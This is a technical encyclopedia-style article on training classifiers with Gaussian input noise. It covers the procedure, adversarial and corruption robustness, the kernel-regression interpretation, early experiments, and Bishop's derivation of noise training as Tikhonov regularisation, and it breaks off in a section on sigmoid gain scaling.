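# Gaussian Noise Data Augmentation for Training Classifiers: Effects on Generalisation and Robustness

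## What training with Gaussian noise is

Gaussian noise data augmentation, or noise training, is a method of training classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs such as photographs into categories. It adds random numbers from a normal (Gaussian) distribution to each input during training and leaves the input's label unchanged. Researchers studied it in the early 1990s as a way to make small neural networks do better on new data. Interest returned in the deep-learning period, mostly because researchers found that image classifiers failed on grainy, blurred or deliberately altered pictures. The survey *Harnessing the Power of Noise* (2024) describes adding random noise to inputs as a long-standing practice in neural network training. Researchers still use the method, and *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) compares networks trained on sets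 with different proportions of noisy pictures.

Most of the evidence concerns images. A computer represents a colour image as a list of numbers giving the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise training adds a separate random number to each of these numbers. The result looks much like a grainy photograph taken in poor light.

### Classifiers, loss and generalisation

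A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. In supervised learning, a training algorithm receives labelled examples and adjusts the model to minimise a loss function, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are (NIST, 2025). A neural network classifier produces one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and the classifier returns the most probable class. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*). The loss on an example is about 0.11 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives it a probability of 0.1.

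Training changes the network's parameters, written θ, which can number in the millions. The algorithm takes a small group of examples (a batch), computes the gradient of the average loss with respect to θ, and moves θ a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times, usually making many passes over the training set.

The average loss over the n training examples is the training loss. What matters in use is the expected loss on a new example from the same source, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the risk:

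R(θ) = E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Here E is the average over all pairs of input x and label y that the source could produce, and L is the loss. A classifier generalises when its performance carries over to inputs outside the training set. The difference between risk and training loss is the generalisation gap, and a model with a small training loss and a large gap has overfitted. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this with a student who memorises the answers to previous years' exams, scores perfectly on any repeated question and cannot answer a new one.

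Researchers cannot compute the risk exactly because they don't know the full distribution of inputs, so they estimate it on a test set of examples kept out of training. This estimate is essential for neural networks. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* describes them as typically expressive enough to fit every training example perfectly, so a low training loss is weak evidence that they will perform well on new inputs. The estimate also assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs, which is not true when a camera lens is dirty or an attacker alters the inputs.

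### The procedure

One step of noise training runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of labelled examples from the training set.
2. For every coordinate of every input in the batch, draw an independent number from N(0, σ²), the normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
3. Add these numbers to the inputs, and clip any result that falls outside the valid range back to the nearest valid value.
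4. Keep the original labels, and compute the loss of the network on the noisy inputs.
5. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to θ and take a step that lowers it.
6. Discard the noise. When the same example comes up again, draw new noise for it.

With σ = 0.1, a pixel value of 0.62 and a noise draw of −0.07 add up to 0.55. A pixel value of 0.97 and a draw of 0.08 add up to 1.05, which clipping reduces to 1. *GaussianNoise* in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, adds different noise to each image in a batch. By default, it uses σ = 0.1 and clips values to the range from 0 to 1.

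Training draws new noise for each image in every pass. If the noise were drawn once and stored, the network would see the same n noisy images each time and could fit them, including their noise. With new draws, 200 passes produce 200 noisy versions of each image, all with the same label. At test time, the standard method adds no noise to the input.

Recipes differ in the noise level σ and in the share of images that receive noise, and both choices affect the results a good deal. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added noise to every image, drawing σ uniformly between zero and a maximum at each iteration. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, added noise to only half of each batch, to preserve performance on clean images.

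Keeping the label assumes that the correct answer for the noisy input is the same as for the clean one. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) state this assumption explicitly in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. A slightly grainy photograph of a frog is still a photograph of a frog. At a large enough σ, no person could recognise the frog, but training still labels the image "frog".

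### The objective

Rusak and colleagues write the quantity that noise training minimises as an average of averages:

minimise over θ: E{(x, y) ~ D} E{δ ~ N(0, σ²I)} [ L(θ, clip(x + δ), y) ]

The outer average is over the data distribution D, and the inner one is over the noise δ. The identity matrix I means that the noise in each coordinate is independent of the rest and has the same variance. Setting σ to zero gives the ordinary risk. In practice, each training step estimates the inner average from a single random draw per example, and the draws average out over many steps.

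*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives a reason why this objective is sensible for a classifier that has to cope with noise. Suppose the aim is to maximise the sum, over training examples, of the logarithm of the probability that the network classifies a noisy copy correctly. That probability is the average, over noise, of a quantity that is 1 when the network is correct and 0 otherwise. This quantity changes only in jumps, so its gradient is useless for training, but the softmax probability of the correct class is a smooth approximation to it. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of the logarithm of this softmax probability is at most the logarithm of its average. Lowering the cross-entropy on noisy inputs therefore raises a lower bound on approximately the original objective.

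This argument omits clipping, as theoretical treatments often do, because clipped noise is no longer exactly Gaussian. Clipping has little effect on a mid-grey pixel at σ = 0.1. On a fully black pixel, however, it cancels every negative draw, which is half of them, and raises the pixel's average brightness by about 0.4σ. At σ = 0.5, even a mid-grey pixel is clipped on about a third of draws.

### How large the noise is

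Researchers measure the size of a change to an input in two main ways. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, so under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03, every pixel value can change by up to 0.03 at once.

The ℓ2 length of Gaussian noise is predictable. The squared change in each coordinate averages σ², so in d dimensions the squared length averages σ²d, and the length is close to σ√d. The spread around that value is about 0.7σ whatever the dimension, so it is negligible relative to the length when d is large. Ford and colleagues work out the numbers for σ = 0.1. In three dimensions, a typical draw lies about 0.17 from the starting point. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values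 each, so d = 3072 and the typical distance is 5.54. Before clipping, which can only shorten the distance, it rarely differs from 5.54 by more than 0.2. One can picture the noisy copies of an image as lying in a thin shell around it, with hardly any near the centre.

The size of the noise differs greatly between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distance. For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.1, the largest change to any one coordinate is typically around 0.37, although most coordinates change by less than 0.1. Research on adversarial attacks often uses an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, or about 0.03. A change that pushes all 3072 coordinates to that limit has an ℓ2 length of only 1.74, less than a third of the noise's ℓ2 length.

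Gaussian noise spreads its length over thousands of directions, so its greater total length does not make it a harsher test than an adversarial perturbation. Along any one direction fixed in advance, the noise moves the image by an amount with standard deviation σ, which is about 0.1 here, compared with a total length of 5.54. If a classifier's answer changes quickly along one particular direction, random noise will barely move the image that way, while an attacker who knows the direction can put the whole allowed perturbation there.

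### Clean, corruption and adversarial accuracy

Accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions. In the example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 40 correct and 10 incorrect predictions give an accuracy of 80%. Reports that noise training "works" can refer to accuracy under any of three conditions, and the evidence differs for each.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs. For images, it is usually measured on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet is far larger, and researchers know it mainly through an annual competition (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014) that began in 2010. The competition's classification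 data has 1000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images (*Training Convolutional Networks with Web Images*, 2018). Papers on robustness generally mean this subset when they write "ImageNet".

Accuracy under common corruptions is accuracy on images with ordinary, non-malicious damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define it as the average accuracy over the corruptions that occur in the world, weighted by how often each occurs. Their test set ImageNet-C approximates this by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities. The four groups of corruptions are noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital effects such as contrast loss, pixelation and JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C does the same for the CIFAR-10 test images.

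Some papers report plain accuracy on these sets, and others report the mean corruption error. To compute this error, one sums a model's error rates over the five severities of a corruption, divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a 2012 network, and averages the ratios over the 15 corruptions. The result is given as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better.

Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions in this benchmark, so a model trained with it has an advantage on the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions because the benchmark should measure how a model copes with corruptions it was not trained on. Rusak and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on the twelve corruptions that are not noise, where a noise-trained model does not have this advantage.

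Accuracy under attack concerns the worst case. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Ford and colleagues define robustness to such changes using the error set, which is the set of all inputs that a given classifier gets wrong. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean input lies farther than some distance ε from the nearest point of the error set, and corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly corrupted input falls outside it. Corruption robustness therefore depends on how large the error set is, while adversarial robustness depends on how close its nearest point is to a clean input.

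Finding the nearest error exactly is infeasible for a large network, so researchers run an attack and count how many inputs survive it. The figure they obtain is an upper limit on the true robustness, because a better attack might find errors that this one missed. The standard choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. For an ℓ∞ limit, each iteration computes

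x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The attack moves each value by a small step α in that direction, and the projection Π then brings the result back within the permitted distance of the original image. PGD is a white-box attack because the attacker needs the network's parameters to compute the gradient.

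Adversarial training turns the attack into a training method. At each step the algorithm runs an attack such as PGD against the current network, replaces the inputs in the batch with the adversarial examples it finds, keeps the labels, and takes the usual gradient step. Mądry and colleagues write the objective as

minimise over θ: E{(x, y) ~ D} [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of permitted changes. Apart from clipping, this is the objective of noise training with the average over random δ replaced by a maximum over allowed δ. The replacement is expensive, since ten iterations of PGD require ten additional gradient computations for every training step, where noise training needs only a call to a random number generator.

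## The first experiments and the kernel explanation

Researchers were adding Gaussian noise to neural network inputs by 1986, several years before the mathematical analyses of the early 1990s. Back-propagation, which computes a network's gradient layer by layer, became widely known the same year. *Experiments on learning by back propagation* (Plaut, Nowlan and Hinton, 1986) applied it to an artificial task modelled on speech recognition. Each input was a synthetic spectrogram, a grid of 54 numbers giving the energy in six frequency bands at nine moments. The network had to decide whether the track of high energy ran level or rose at the start. Track cells had the value 0.4 and background cells 0.1. The researchers then added Gaussian noise, with standard deviation 0.15 on the track and 0.1 on the background, and reset negative values to zero.

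In *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*, Plaut and Hinton (1987) first trained the network on a fixed set of 1000 noisy examples. Its 24 hidden units (the units between the inputs and the outputs) were enough to fit the particular noise in those examples, and it did poorly on new ones. They then generated a new example for every presentation, and after 250,000 examples the network's accuracy was 97.8%. They judged this very close to the best possible result, since noise sometimes makes a rising track look exactly like a level one. The experiment is good evidence for drawing fresh noise every time, but it doesn't show whether training with noise helps on clean inputs, because noise was part of the task and the test examples were noisy too.

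Elman and Zipser, in *Learning the hidden structure of speech* (1988), tested on clean inputs. They used 505 recordings of one speaker saying nine easily confused syllables (ba, bi, bu, da and so on), and turned each recording into 320 numbers. They trained networks with two to six hidden units on half of the recordings and tested them on the other half. Networks trained without noise labelled the training half perfectly, but on the test half they made 16% errors on whole syllables, 7.9% on consonants and 1.5% on vowels.

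Simply adding random noise to the inputs made these results worse, but noise in proportion to each value improved them. Elman and Zipser replaced each input x with x + xr, where r was drawn at random between −0.5 and 0.5. The test errors fell to 10% on syllables, 5.0% on consonants and 0.3% on vowels, and the networks still labelled the clean training half perfectly. This noise was not Gaussian, and its size varied from one coordinate to the next, so the result is better evidence for noise training in general than for the Gaussian version. Elman and Zipser argued that noise helps because it in effect enlarges the data set and blurs accidental features of individual recordings, which the network might otherwise learn instead of the real differences between sounds.

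Sietsma and Dow began studying noise through their work on pruning, the removal of units from a trained network. In their 1991 article, *Creating artificial neural networks that generalize*, they tested the idea that a network with few units in its first hidden layer generalises better than one with many. They trained large networks on a classification task, pruned them to the smallest size that could still do it, and tested both versions on noisy training inputs and on new patterns. The idea was false for networks trained with noise. The pruned networks still classified the training set correctly, but they generalised worse than the larger ones. Networks trained with noise also had fewer units that could be removed. Researchers at the time usually worried that a large network would overfit, but these results suggested that noise could make the extra units useful.

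### Noisy copies as samples from a density

Lasse Holmström and Petri Koistinen, at the University of Helsinki, asked which function a network learns when its training set consists of noisy copies of the data. They published their answer in a conference paper, *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise* (Koistinen and Holmström, 1991), and in a longer journal article in 1992. Their answer connects noise training to kernel methods, statistical techniques from the 1950s and 1960s that estimate a quantity at one point by averaging over nearby data.

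Take n training examples with inputs x₁, …, xₙ and labels y₁, …, yₙ. Producing a noisy copy amounts to picking one example at random, each with probability 1/n, and adding Gaussian noise to its input. The noisy copies of xᵢ form a Gaussian bump centred on xᵢ, and all the noisy copies together follow the average of the n bumps:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ N(x; xᵢ, σ²I)

Here N(x; xᵢ, σ²I) is the value at x of the normal density with centre xᵢ and standard deviation σ in every direction. Statisticians call f a kernel density estimate. It spreads the probability from the n isolated training points over the whole input space, with most of it near those points.

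If the loss is the squared error, (y − g(x))², where g(x) is the network's output, then the output with the lowest average loss at a given x is the mean label of the noisy copies that land there. A network that could represent any function and was trained on unlimited noisy copies would therefore output this mean at each x.

To compute this mean, one needs the probability that a copy found at x came from example i. All examples were equally likely at the start, so by Bayes' rule this probability is the height of bump i at x divided by the total height of all the bumps. The normalising constants of the Gaussians cancel, which leaves

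m(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

This is the Nadaraya–Watson formula, which Nadaraya and Watson published independently in 1964 as a regression method. The output is a weighted average of all the training labels, and each label's weight falls as its input gets farther from x. The noise level σ controls how fast the weight falls.

For classification, the label is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the correct class. The formula then gives, for each class, the share of the total weight that belongs to training points of that class. Koistinen and Holmström point out that these shares estimate the class probabilities at x. They worked with squared error, but the result also holds for the cross-entropy loss of modern classifiers, because the probabilities that minimise average cross-entropy at x are also the class shares among the noisy copies that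 land there.

### A worked example

Suppose the inputs are single numbers and there are three training points: 0 in class A, and 1 and 2 in class B. The ideal noise-trained network has to classify x = 0.4, which lies at distances 0.4, 0.6 and 1.6 from these points.

With σ = 0.5, the denominator 2σ² is 0.5. The three exponentials are exp(−0.32) = 0.726, exp(−0.72) = 0.487 and exp(−5.12) = 0.006, which sum to 1.219. Class A gets 0.726/1.219, or about 0.60, and class B gets the remaining 0.40. The network predicts A, the class of the nearest point.

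With σ = 2, the exponentials are 0.980, 0.956 and 0.726. All three points now count almost equally, and two of them belong to B, so the weight for A drops to about 0.37 and the network predicts B. The prediction changes from A to B at σ ≈ 0.79.

The formula reduces to a familiar classifier at each extreme of σ. As σ approaches zero, the nearest training point gets all the weight, and the ideal network copies its label. As σ grows without limit, every training point gets the same weight, and the network outputs the class proportions of the training set (one third A, two thirds B) for every x. Useful noise levels lie between these extremes, where the average covers enough neighbours to smooth out random quirks of the sample but not so many that it erases the boundary between the classes.

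### Choosing the noise level

Because the ideal network is a kernel estimator, Koistinen and Holmström could use statisticians' existing rules for choosing the width of a kernel. They tried two, both of which leave out one training point at a time.

The error rule predicts the label of each training point from all the others with the Nadaraya–Watson formula, and chooses the σ that gives the smallest total squared error. The likelihood rule ignores the labels. It computes the density that the bumps on the other points assign to each training input, multiplies these densities, and chooses the σ that makes the product largest. Both rules must leave out the point itself, because otherwise shrinking σ to zero would make the predicted label exactly right and the density infinite, and both rules would select σ = 0, which means no noise.

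The two rules can give very different noise levels on small samples. For the three points above, the likelihood rule gives σ ≈ 1.25, and the ideal network then classifies 0.4 as B. The error rule gives a σ as close to zero as possible, because the points at 0 and 1 contribute the same error whatever σ is, while the prediction at 2 improves steadily as σ shrinks and the distant class A point loses its influence. Three points are far too few for either rule, but the results also differed in one of Koistinen and Holmström's experiments with 40 training points, where the average noise level was 0.149 under the likelihood rule and 0.276 under the error rule.

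Holmström and Koistinen also proved that noise training is consistent under certain technical conditions, meaning that its error approaches the lowest attainable value as the number of training examples, n, grows. Kernel regression classically needs σ to shrink towards zero, so that blurring disappears, but slowly enough that nσᵈ (with d the number of input dimensions) still grows without bound, so that more and more points contribute to the average at each location. The economist Halbert White had shown in 1989 that training without noise has a similar guarantee. Consistency therefore rules out lasting harm from noise if σ shrinks properly, but gives no reason to expect a gain at any particular sample size. In their 1992 article, Holmström and Koistinen state that they have not proved that noise always improves generalisation. They offer a justified way of choosing the noise for those who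 decide to use it.

### What the simulations found

Koistinen and Holmström compared plain training, noise training and direct use of the kernel formula on two artificial problems they had designed, so they knew the correct answers exactly.

In their classification problem, the inputs had four dimensions and came from two Gaussian clouds, with standard deviation 1 for one class and 2 for the other. Because the clouds overlap, no classifier can get an error rate below 11.6%. The network had six hidden units, two outputs and 44 adjustable weights. For noise training, the researchers replaced the n original examples with 10n noisy ones, adding noise only to the inputs, and used the likelihood rule to choose a separate noise level for each class. They repeated everything 25 times.

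| Training examples | Plain training | Noise training | Kernel formula, likelihood rule | Kernel formula, error rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 28.1% | 18.9% | 20.1% | 20.7% |
| 88 | 26.4% | 16.3% | 18.2% | 18.4% |
| 176 | 21.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% | 16.4% |

With 44 examples for 44 weights, noise removed more than half of the avoidable error, and the standard deviation between repetitions fell from 5.4 to 1.8 percentage points. Training with noise on 44 examples also beat plain training on 176. The noise was heavy, with the rule setting σ at about 0.8 times each class's own standard deviation for 44 examples and about 0.67 times for 176. The consistency argument requires this decrease as the number of examples grows.

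The noise-trained network also did slightly better than the kernel formula, which gives the function the network would converge to if it were infinitely flexible. A network with six hidden units can't match that function exactly, and this restriction seems to have helped on this problem.

The order was reversed on the other problem, which was to recover a sine curve from noisy measurements using a network with 13 hidden units. The researchers added noise to both the inputs and the target values. With 40 data points, the mean squared distance from the true curve was 0.0218 for plain training, 0.0104 for noise training and 0.0045 or less for the kernel formula. The paper attributes the success of noise training here partly to favourable choices of the number of points and the measurement error.

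Mitani, Hamamoto and Tomita (1996), in *Evaluation of the Noise Injection in High Dimensions*, used problems with more inputs and fewer examples per input. They drew two Gaussian classes in 8, 16, 24 or 32 dimensions, with 32 training examples per class. They trained networks with 8 or 256 hidden units and drew new noise at each iteration. They tried noise variances of 0.1, 1 and 5 (σ of about 0.32, 1 and 2.2) and averaged each result over 100 trials with 2000 test examples.

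Noise improved generalisation in almost all of these settings. In a further experiment with as many examples per class as dimensions, a variance of 1 helped in every case. The gain was clearest when the classes overlapped little and the network was small. The link with overlap fits the kernel view, since blurring does little harm when the classes are well apart. Mitani and colleagues recommend a variance of at most 1, and believe that this holds whatever the dimension or network size. But their classes had variances of about 1, so the limit is relative to the spread of the data. Noise with a variance of 1 would obscure an image whose pixels range from 0 to 1.

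### Fixed copies and fresh noise

Koistinen and Holmström trained on a fixed set of ten noisy copies per example, while Plaut and colleagues had found a fixed set of noisy examples inadequate. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs*, looked at how many copies are enough. They trained a network with hidden layers of 50 and 10 units on 31 points in the plane, which a straight line could almost separate into two classes. The network had 671 weights, more than twenty per point, and learned a complicated boundary with abrupt transitions.

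Reed and Marks then replaced each point with noisy copies (σ = 0.1). Five or ten copies per point still gave complicated boundaries. Thirty copies (930 points in total) gave a simpler, more gradual boundary with a few kinks. They note that the network trained for far longer on the enlarged set, with 2,325,000 presentations against 22,444 for the original, so the kinks might not have appeared in an equally short run. Even so, the larger set alone did not prevent overfitting.

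The kernel view explains the gap between fixed copies and fresh noise. The Nadaraya–Watson formula describes training on the whole density f, whereas a finite set of copies is only a sample from f and has chance features that f lacks. According to Reed and Marks, fixed copies are still useful in practice because some training algorithms adjust their steps by comparing the loss from one iteration to the next, and fresh noise makes that comparison unreliable.

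Reed and Marks also tried adding noise after training. They fed the overfitted network many noisy versions of each input, with σ = 0.1, and averaged the outputs. This smoothed the network's response without retraining, but made each prediction slower.

### Noise on weights and outputs

In a 1992 conference paper, Murray and Edwards added noise to a network's weights during training, rather than to its inputs. They predicted mathematically that this would improve generalisation and fault tolerance, and reported that simulations on two classification problems supported the prediction.

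Guozhong An's *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* (1996) derives the function that training minimises when noise is added to the inputs, weights or outputs. Input noise favours outputs that vary smoothly with the input, and weight noise favours outputs that vary smoothly with the weights. Weak output noise only adds a constant to the objective, so it can't improve generalisation.

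Squared error shows why. If independent noise e with mean zero and variance s² is added to the target y, the average loss is

E[(y + e − g(x))²] = (y − g(x))² + s²

The extra term s² does not depend on the network, so the same weights minimise the loss with or without it. Koistinen and Holmström likewise obtain the same Nadaraya–Watson formula whether they add noise to the inputs alone or to both inputs and targets, provided the target noise averages to zero.

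An's simulations covered one regression and one classification problem. Input noise improved generalisation on both, weight noise improved it only on the classification problem, and other kinds of noise had practically no effect. Two problems are weak evidence for ranking the kinds of noise, but the results fit the theory, and input noise has remained the usual choice for data augmentation.

An's approach, which studies the loss instead of the ideal output, has a longer history. Kiyotoshi Matsuoka argued in 1992 that input noise makes a network less sensitive to changes in its inputs, though others corrected an error in his derivation. As late as 1997, Grandvalet and colleagues wrote in *Noise Injection* that a justification for the improvement "remains elusive". They pointed out that averaging a function over Gaussian noise is mathematically the same as letting heat spread through a material,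 with the variance of the noise corresponding to time. A sharp peak in the loss around one training point flattens out as the noise grows, the way a hot spot on a metal plate does over time.

### Vicinal risk minimisation

In 2000, Olivier Chapelle, Jason Weston, Léon Bottou and Vladimir Vapnik restated the idea in a form that does not depend on squared error or on kernel regression. They called it vicinal risk minimisation. It takes the ordinary training loss, replaces each training point by a distribution V(xᵢ) over its neighbourhood, or vicinity, and minimises

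(1/n) Σᵢ E{x′ ~ V(xᵢ)} [ L(θ, x′, yᵢ) ]

If V(xᵢ) is the single point xᵢ, this is ordinary training. If V(xᵢ) is a Gaussian with centre xᵢ and standard deviation σ, it is noise training without clipping. The formula works with any loss and any model.

The shape of the neighbourhood is also a choice. A Gaussian neighbourhood extends equally far in every direction in pixel space, although most of those directions lead to grainy pictures that a camera is unlikely to produce in good light. Shifting or mirroring a photograph gives a neighbourhood of realistic pictures that can be far from the original in ℓ2 distance. Mixup, a later augmentation method, averages two training images and their labels using the same weights.

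Because photographs have many dimensions, the kernel formula gives practically all the weight to the nearest training image. Suppose the training image nearest to a CIFAR-10 test image lies at an ℓ2 distance of 8, and the next nearest at 8.1. With σ = 0.1, the ratio of their weights is exp((8.1² − 8²)/0.02), or about e⁸⁰, so the ideal noise-trained network copies the nearest image's label. Classifying by the nearest image in raw pixel distance gets fewer than 40% of CIFAR-10 test images right, while ordinary convolutional networks get more than 90%.

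In Koistinen and Holmström's four-dimensional problem, the noise was nearly as wide as the classes, and the bumps of neighbouring examples overlapped heavily. At σ = 0.1 on images they hardly overlap, so averaging over neighbours' labels can't explain why noise changes a deep network's behaviour. The noise must instead affect how the network's output varies close to each training image and how the network extends that behaviour to the space between images. The kernel formula gives no useful guidance on the second effect.

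## Why small noise acts as a smoothness penalty

When the noise is small, the average loss over noisy copies of a training image is roughly the loss on the clean image plus a penalty that grows with the steepness of the network's output at that image. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) gives the standard derivation.

### The extra term in the loss

Take a network with one output g(x), a target y and the squared error (g(x) − y)². Add noise δ ~ N(0, σ²I) to the input. For small δ, a Taylor expansion approximates the new output from the slopes and curvatures of g at the clean input:

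g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + Σᵢ δᵢ ∂g/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ δᵢδⱼ ∂²g/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

Write r = g(x) − y for the error on the clean input. Subtracting y, squaring, and dropping everything with three or more factors of δ leaves

(g(x + δ) − y)² ≈ r² + 2r Σᵢ δᵢ ∂g/∂xᵢ + (Σᵢ δᵢ ∂g/∂xᵢ)² + r Σᵢ Σⱼ δᵢδⱼ ∂²g/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

The next step is to average over the noise. Each δᵢ has mean zero, so the second term disappears. The coordinates of the noise are independent, so δᵢδⱼ averages to zero unless i = j, when it averages to σ². The result is

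E[(g(x + δ) − y)²] ≈ r² + σ²‖∇g(x)‖² + σ² r ∇²g(x)

Here ‖∇g(x)‖² is the sum of the squared slopes, one for each input coordinate, and ∇²g(x) is the sum of the second derivatives, which measures curvature. (Bishop's journal article has an extra factor of ½ on the last term. This looks like a slip, since his technical report of the same year doesn't have it.)

The two additions have different causes. Noise makes the output vary from one draw to the next, with variance about σ²‖∇g‖², which always increases the expected squared error. Where g curves, noise also shifts the average output by about ½σ²∇²g, which can move it towards the target or away from it. Suppose g(x) = x², the input is 1 and the target is 4. The slope is 2, the second derivative is 2 and r is −3, so the clean loss is 9 and the noise adds σ²(4 − 6) = −2σ². Noise lowers the average loss here because it raises the average output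 from 1 to 1 + σ², closer to the target.

Bishop credits Andrew Webb with deriving this expression first. He traces the error in Matsuoka's 1992 derivation to an inconsistent Taylor expansion, which led to incorrect second-order terms. In the main text of their chapter, Reed and Marks keep only the linear part of the expansion and reach the gradient penalty in two lines, but this omits a curvature term of the same order in σ. In his technical report, Bishop objects that *Similarities of error regularization, sigmoid gain scaling, target smoothing* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1995) discards the second-derivative terms arbitrarily.

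### Why the curvature term drops out

Bishop's contribution was a reason to discard the second-derivative terms. With them, the expression is a poor training objective. Second derivatives take a lot of computation, and the curvature term can be negative, so an algorithm could keep lowering the objective by bending g more sharply.

His argument assumes plenty of data and a network flexible enough to fit them. Without noise, the best output at a given x is again the mean of the targets there. If 70% of the examples at x have target 1 and 30% have target 0, the best output is 0.7. The individual errors are then −0.3 and 0.7, which are large, but their average is 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. Adding noise moves the best output away from the mean target only by an amount proportional to σ². At the minimum, then, the average of r is of order σ², and the curvature term, which multiplies r by another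 σ², is of order σ⁴. The expansion has already neglected terms of that size. What remains is

E[(g(x) − y)²] + σ² E[‖∇g(x)‖²]

The second part is never negative and involves only first derivatives. It is one of the penalties on squared derivatives known as Tikhonov regularisers, and the noise variance σ² sets its strength.

Bishop concludes that the same function minimises both objectives, which is too strong. The curvature term is almost zero at the minimum, but it still changes when g changes, so it affects where the minimum lies. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly along a line and the target is exactly x². Noise training then converges to the average of (x − δ)², which is x² + σ². The objective with the gradient penalty is instead minimised by x² + 2σ², except near the ends of the line. Both methods raise the curve, but the penalty raises it twice as much. Calling them equivalent is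 therefore right about the kind of effect but only roughly right about its size.

### Linear and logistic models

For a linear model, g(x) = w·x + b, the squared-error result is exact for any σ because the model has no curvature. Noise changes the output by w·δ, which has mean zero and variance σ²‖w‖², so the average loss rises by σ²‖w‖². With w = (3, −2) and σ = 0.1, the increase is 0.01 × (9 + 4) = 0.13, whatever the input and the target. As Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) point out in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, this is ridge regression, a standard method that adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The offset b is not penalised.

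Noise shrinks the weights because it adds σ² to the variance of the input without changing the input's covariance with the target. If a single input has variance 1 and the best slope without noise is 2, the best slope with noise is 2/(1 + σ²), which is 1.98 at σ = 0.1 and 1 at σ = 1.

Bishop gives a version for cross-entropy too. With two classes, a network computes a score a(x), called a logit, and turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) for class 1. As a function of the logit, the loss has slope p − y and second derivative p(1 − p), where y is 1 or 0. The same steps as before give

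E[loss] ≈ clean loss + ½σ² p(1 − p)‖∇a(x)‖² + ½σ² (p − y)∇²a(x)

The last term drops out when p equals the true probability of class 1, because p − y then averages to zero. Bishop writes the remaining penalty in terms of the gradient of p, as ½σ²‖∇p‖²/(p(1 − p)).

In logistic regression the logit is linear, so ∇a is the weight vector and the penalty is about ½σ²p(1 − p)‖w‖². With the weights and noise above, it is 0.016 at p = 0.5, 0.0059 at p = 0.9 and 0.0006 at p = 0.99. Wager and colleagues conclude that the penalty favours both small weights and confident predictions. They also show that the exact penalty does not depend on the labels, because the loss is ln(1 + eᵃ) − ya and the noise in the term containing y is linear and averages to zero. For such models, this formally justifies the usual practice of training on noisy inputs and predicting on clean ones.

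The penalty fades at high confidence partly because of the approximation. Wager and colleagues found the formula generally very accurate, but too high near p = 0.5 and too low for very confident predictions. The errors are large when the noise is strong. If the noise gives the logit a standard deviation of 2, the formula gives a penalty of 0.5 at p = 0.5, while the exact value is about 0.37. At p = 0.993, it gives 0.013, while the exact value is about 0.031. The second-order expansion takes into account only the loss around the clean input, which is nearly flat for a confident prediction, but a large draw of noise can carry the input across the boundary, where the loss is steep. For dropout, which sets randomly chosen inputs to zero, *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) also finds that the exact penalty does not decrease with confidence as it does in the expansion.

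Deep networks often fit their training images with probabilities close to 1. Noise keeps affecting them after that point as long as some noise draws can still change the prediction, although the small-noise formula implies that it has little effect.

### Averaging over noise by rescaling sigmoids

*An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992) showed that the output of one kind of network can be averaged over noise without sampling. The network has one hidden layer and a linear output. Each hidden unit computes Φ(w·x − θ), where θ is a threshold and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. Φ is an S-shaped curve very similar to the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) that networks of the time normally used.

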